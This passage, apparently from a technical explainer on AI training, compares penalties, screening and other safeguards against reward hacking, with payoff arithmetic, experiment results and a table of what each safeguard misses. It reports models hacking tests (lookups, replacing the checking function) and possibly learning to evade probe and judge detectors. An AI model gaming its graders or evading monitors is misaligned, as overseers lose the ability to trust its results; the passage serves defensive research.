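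In the failed run, the penalty was slightly too small. A solution that passed earned 3 points, correct formatting earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. A hack therefore earned 0.5 if the detector caught it and 3.5 if the detector missed it. With 90 per cent of hacks caught, the average hack earned 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. By the payoff condition, the penalty had to exceed 3.33, or 3.75 if the detector also wrongly penalised a tenth of the honest failures. If the penalty only equals the reward for passing, hacking earns more on average than honest failure whenever the detector misses some hacks.

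False alarms do more harm when the penalty is larger. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the team used as a judge, caught about 85 to 95 per cent of hacks but was right about only half of all answers, because it flagged so much honest work. Penalizing the answers it flagged still gave some protection against hacking, but the model being trained learned noticeably less programming. Across the 15 penalty runs, the correlation between the detector's accuracy and the trained model's final programming score was 0.75.

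The team also looked for signs of evasion. In runs where hacking took off, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps. They considered this suggestive of evasion but had too few runs to be sure. Accuracy could also have fallen because hacks became more common, even if the detector's error rates stayed the same. Suppose a detector catches 70 per cent of hacks and correctly clears 90 per cent of other answers. With no hacks, it is right 90 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of answers are hacks, it is right 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 74 per cent of the time, 16 points lower. To establish evasion, researchers have to track the detection rate for hacks separately from the false-alarm rate.

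There was some evidence of a real change. The judge was worse at assessing long answers, and in one run where hacking rose sharply, the answers became much longer than in other runs. Fel and colleagues warn that a model can learn evasion even from a detached score. They also cite Cundy and Gleave (2025) in support, who studied lie detectors in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

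### Penalties compared with screening

With screening, developers delete flagged answers before calculating the update instead of penalising them. This seems safer because a false alarm only removes an honest answer, whereas a penalty discourages it. But screening also doesn't discourage the hacks it catches.

To see the difference, suppose the detector catches only one of the two lookups in the earlier group of eight programs, which also had one honest loop and five failures.

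| Treatment | Advantage of the caught lookup | Advantage of the missed lookup | Advantage of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Screening | None (deleted) | +1.58 | +1.58 |
| Penalty equal to the reward | −0.58 | +1.73 | +1.73 |

The penalty and screening both strengthen the missed lookup more than training without a detector would, but the penalty also pushes against the caught lookup. If the two lookups are nearly identical, this cancels much of the increase for the missed one, and the net push towards lookups is +1.15, compared with +1.58 under screening. If they are very different, penalizing the caught lookup does little to discourage the missed one.

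In the MATS runs, hacking rose above 20 per cent in four of the 15 runs with screening and one of the 15 with a penalty. A difference of that size could easily be chance (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.33), but deleting the cheating attempts was also less reliable than penalties in the number-puzzle experiment. Even with the true labels, the MATS team saw hacking rise to 0.9 per cent under screening. The model kept trying to replace the checking function in answers that were otherwise correct, and screening did not remove these answers because they did not count as hacks.

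Heavy screening can make the problem worse. In one run, the probe's accuracy dropped sharply and screening eventually deleted more than half of the answers. Few correct solutions remained, so undetected hacks dominated the update. A developer who uses screening should track how much of each batch remains as well as how many hacks the detector finds.

Screening has advantages. At the same detector accuracy, the MATS team's screened models solved more programming problems, by about 2.3 points. Screening also avoided the shift in activations that Wong and colleagues saw under a penalty. Penalties seem better at stopping hacks, but screening may do less damage to a probe that the developer wants to keep using.

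### Using flagged hacks without penalising them

A detector can also influence training without changing the reward. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT, which adds extra parameters to the model. Updates from detected hacks go only into these parameters, which the developer removes after training. The researchers report that removing them can prevent reward hacks, including ones the detector couldn't recognise, while the model still learns the intended task.

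This method is promising because a penalty tends to reinforce undetected hacks. If the removable parameters learn from the flagged examples to hack in general, they may also produce many of the unflagged hacks, leaving less for the rest of the network to learn. That explanation would not apply to a hack that has little in common with the flagged ones. Hu, Ward and colleagues tested only small models and simple detectors, so it is not yet known whether the method works on hacks that take many steps.

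The MATS team tried inoculation prompting, which needs no detector. During training, they added an instruction that asked the model to hack or presented hacking as acceptable, then removed it for the test. The idea is that the model learns to hack when asked rather than by default. Some runs ended with little hacking, but others ended with almost as much as runs without the instruction. The prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced programming performance most. Inoculation prompting therefore can't replace a detector or a better grader, but it adds no pressure to evade a detector.

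### What each safeguard covers

The table compares five safeguards that a developer might combine with either approach.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Detached score | Gradients that change the activations so that the same text scores lower | New hacks that the detector misses, and indirect shifts in the activations |
| Frozen scoring model | Any change in the score of a fixed text | Hacks that look honest to the frozen model |
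| Detector never used in training | Direct pressure to evade that detector | Ordinary drift, and blind spots shared with a detector in the reward |
| Periodic refits | A distinction that has moved within the activations | Wrongly labelled hacks, and information that this type of probe can't read |
| Strict outcome checks | Hacks that every detector misses | Hacks that also pass the strict check, and tasks that have no such check |

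Detaching the score is the easiest of these to recommend. In the number-puzzle experiment, it stopped the cheating about as well as attaching the score and damaged the original probe far less. A frozen scoring model offers more protection, but it requires running a second model on every answer and uses only the trained model's written output.

How easily a model can evade the detector also depends on whether the developer takes the mean or the maximum of the token scores in an answer, as Fel and colleagues point out. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to ten tokens in an answer of 1,000 and 0.1 to the rest. The mean is 0.108, so the answer looks harmless, while the maximum is 0.9. A maximum is more sensitive to a single false alarm, so the developer has to check it on long honest answers too.

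Refitting a probe is useful when the developer wants to read the model's activations after training. If the refitted probe goes into the reward, training puts the same pressure on the new direction. Repeating this often enough could push the distinction into a form that linear probes can't read, as happened when Fel and colleagues repeatedly applied erasure to a small network. It therefore seems wiser to use refitted probes only for measurement and to hold back some labelled hacks to test them.

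Strict outcome checks are the only safeguard in the table that doesn't rely on interpreting the model's text or activations. They also supply labels for refitting. If developers have many strict tests, they can add most of them to the grader, which reduces hacking directly, and keep the rest out of training. The more tests they hold back, the less likely a hack is to pass them all. If a program that hacks passes each test half the time, and the tests are independent, it passes both of two tests 25 per cent of the time and all of five about 3 per cent. Real tests overlap, so the benefit of adding more is usually smaller.

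For the many tasks that have no strict automatic check, a developer can have people review a random sample of the answers that the detector didn't flag, because any missed hacks must be among them. If reviewers find no hacks in 100 such answers, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of unflagged answers are hacks, provided that the reviewers can recognise them. Human review is slow, but it can catch hacks that both the first detector and a second one would miss.

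With these safeguards, developers can use some detectors in training and keep others for measurement. The two groups should differ in kind, since Wong and colleagues found that training against one language-model judge also made other judges less accurate. The best-supported combination is a text detector in the reward and an activation probe outside it, as in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. That training was fairly short, so a developer would still need outcome checks to find out when the probe stops working. These checks must run until training ends, because hacking can decline and then return, as it did in the Python experiment by Anwar and colleagues.
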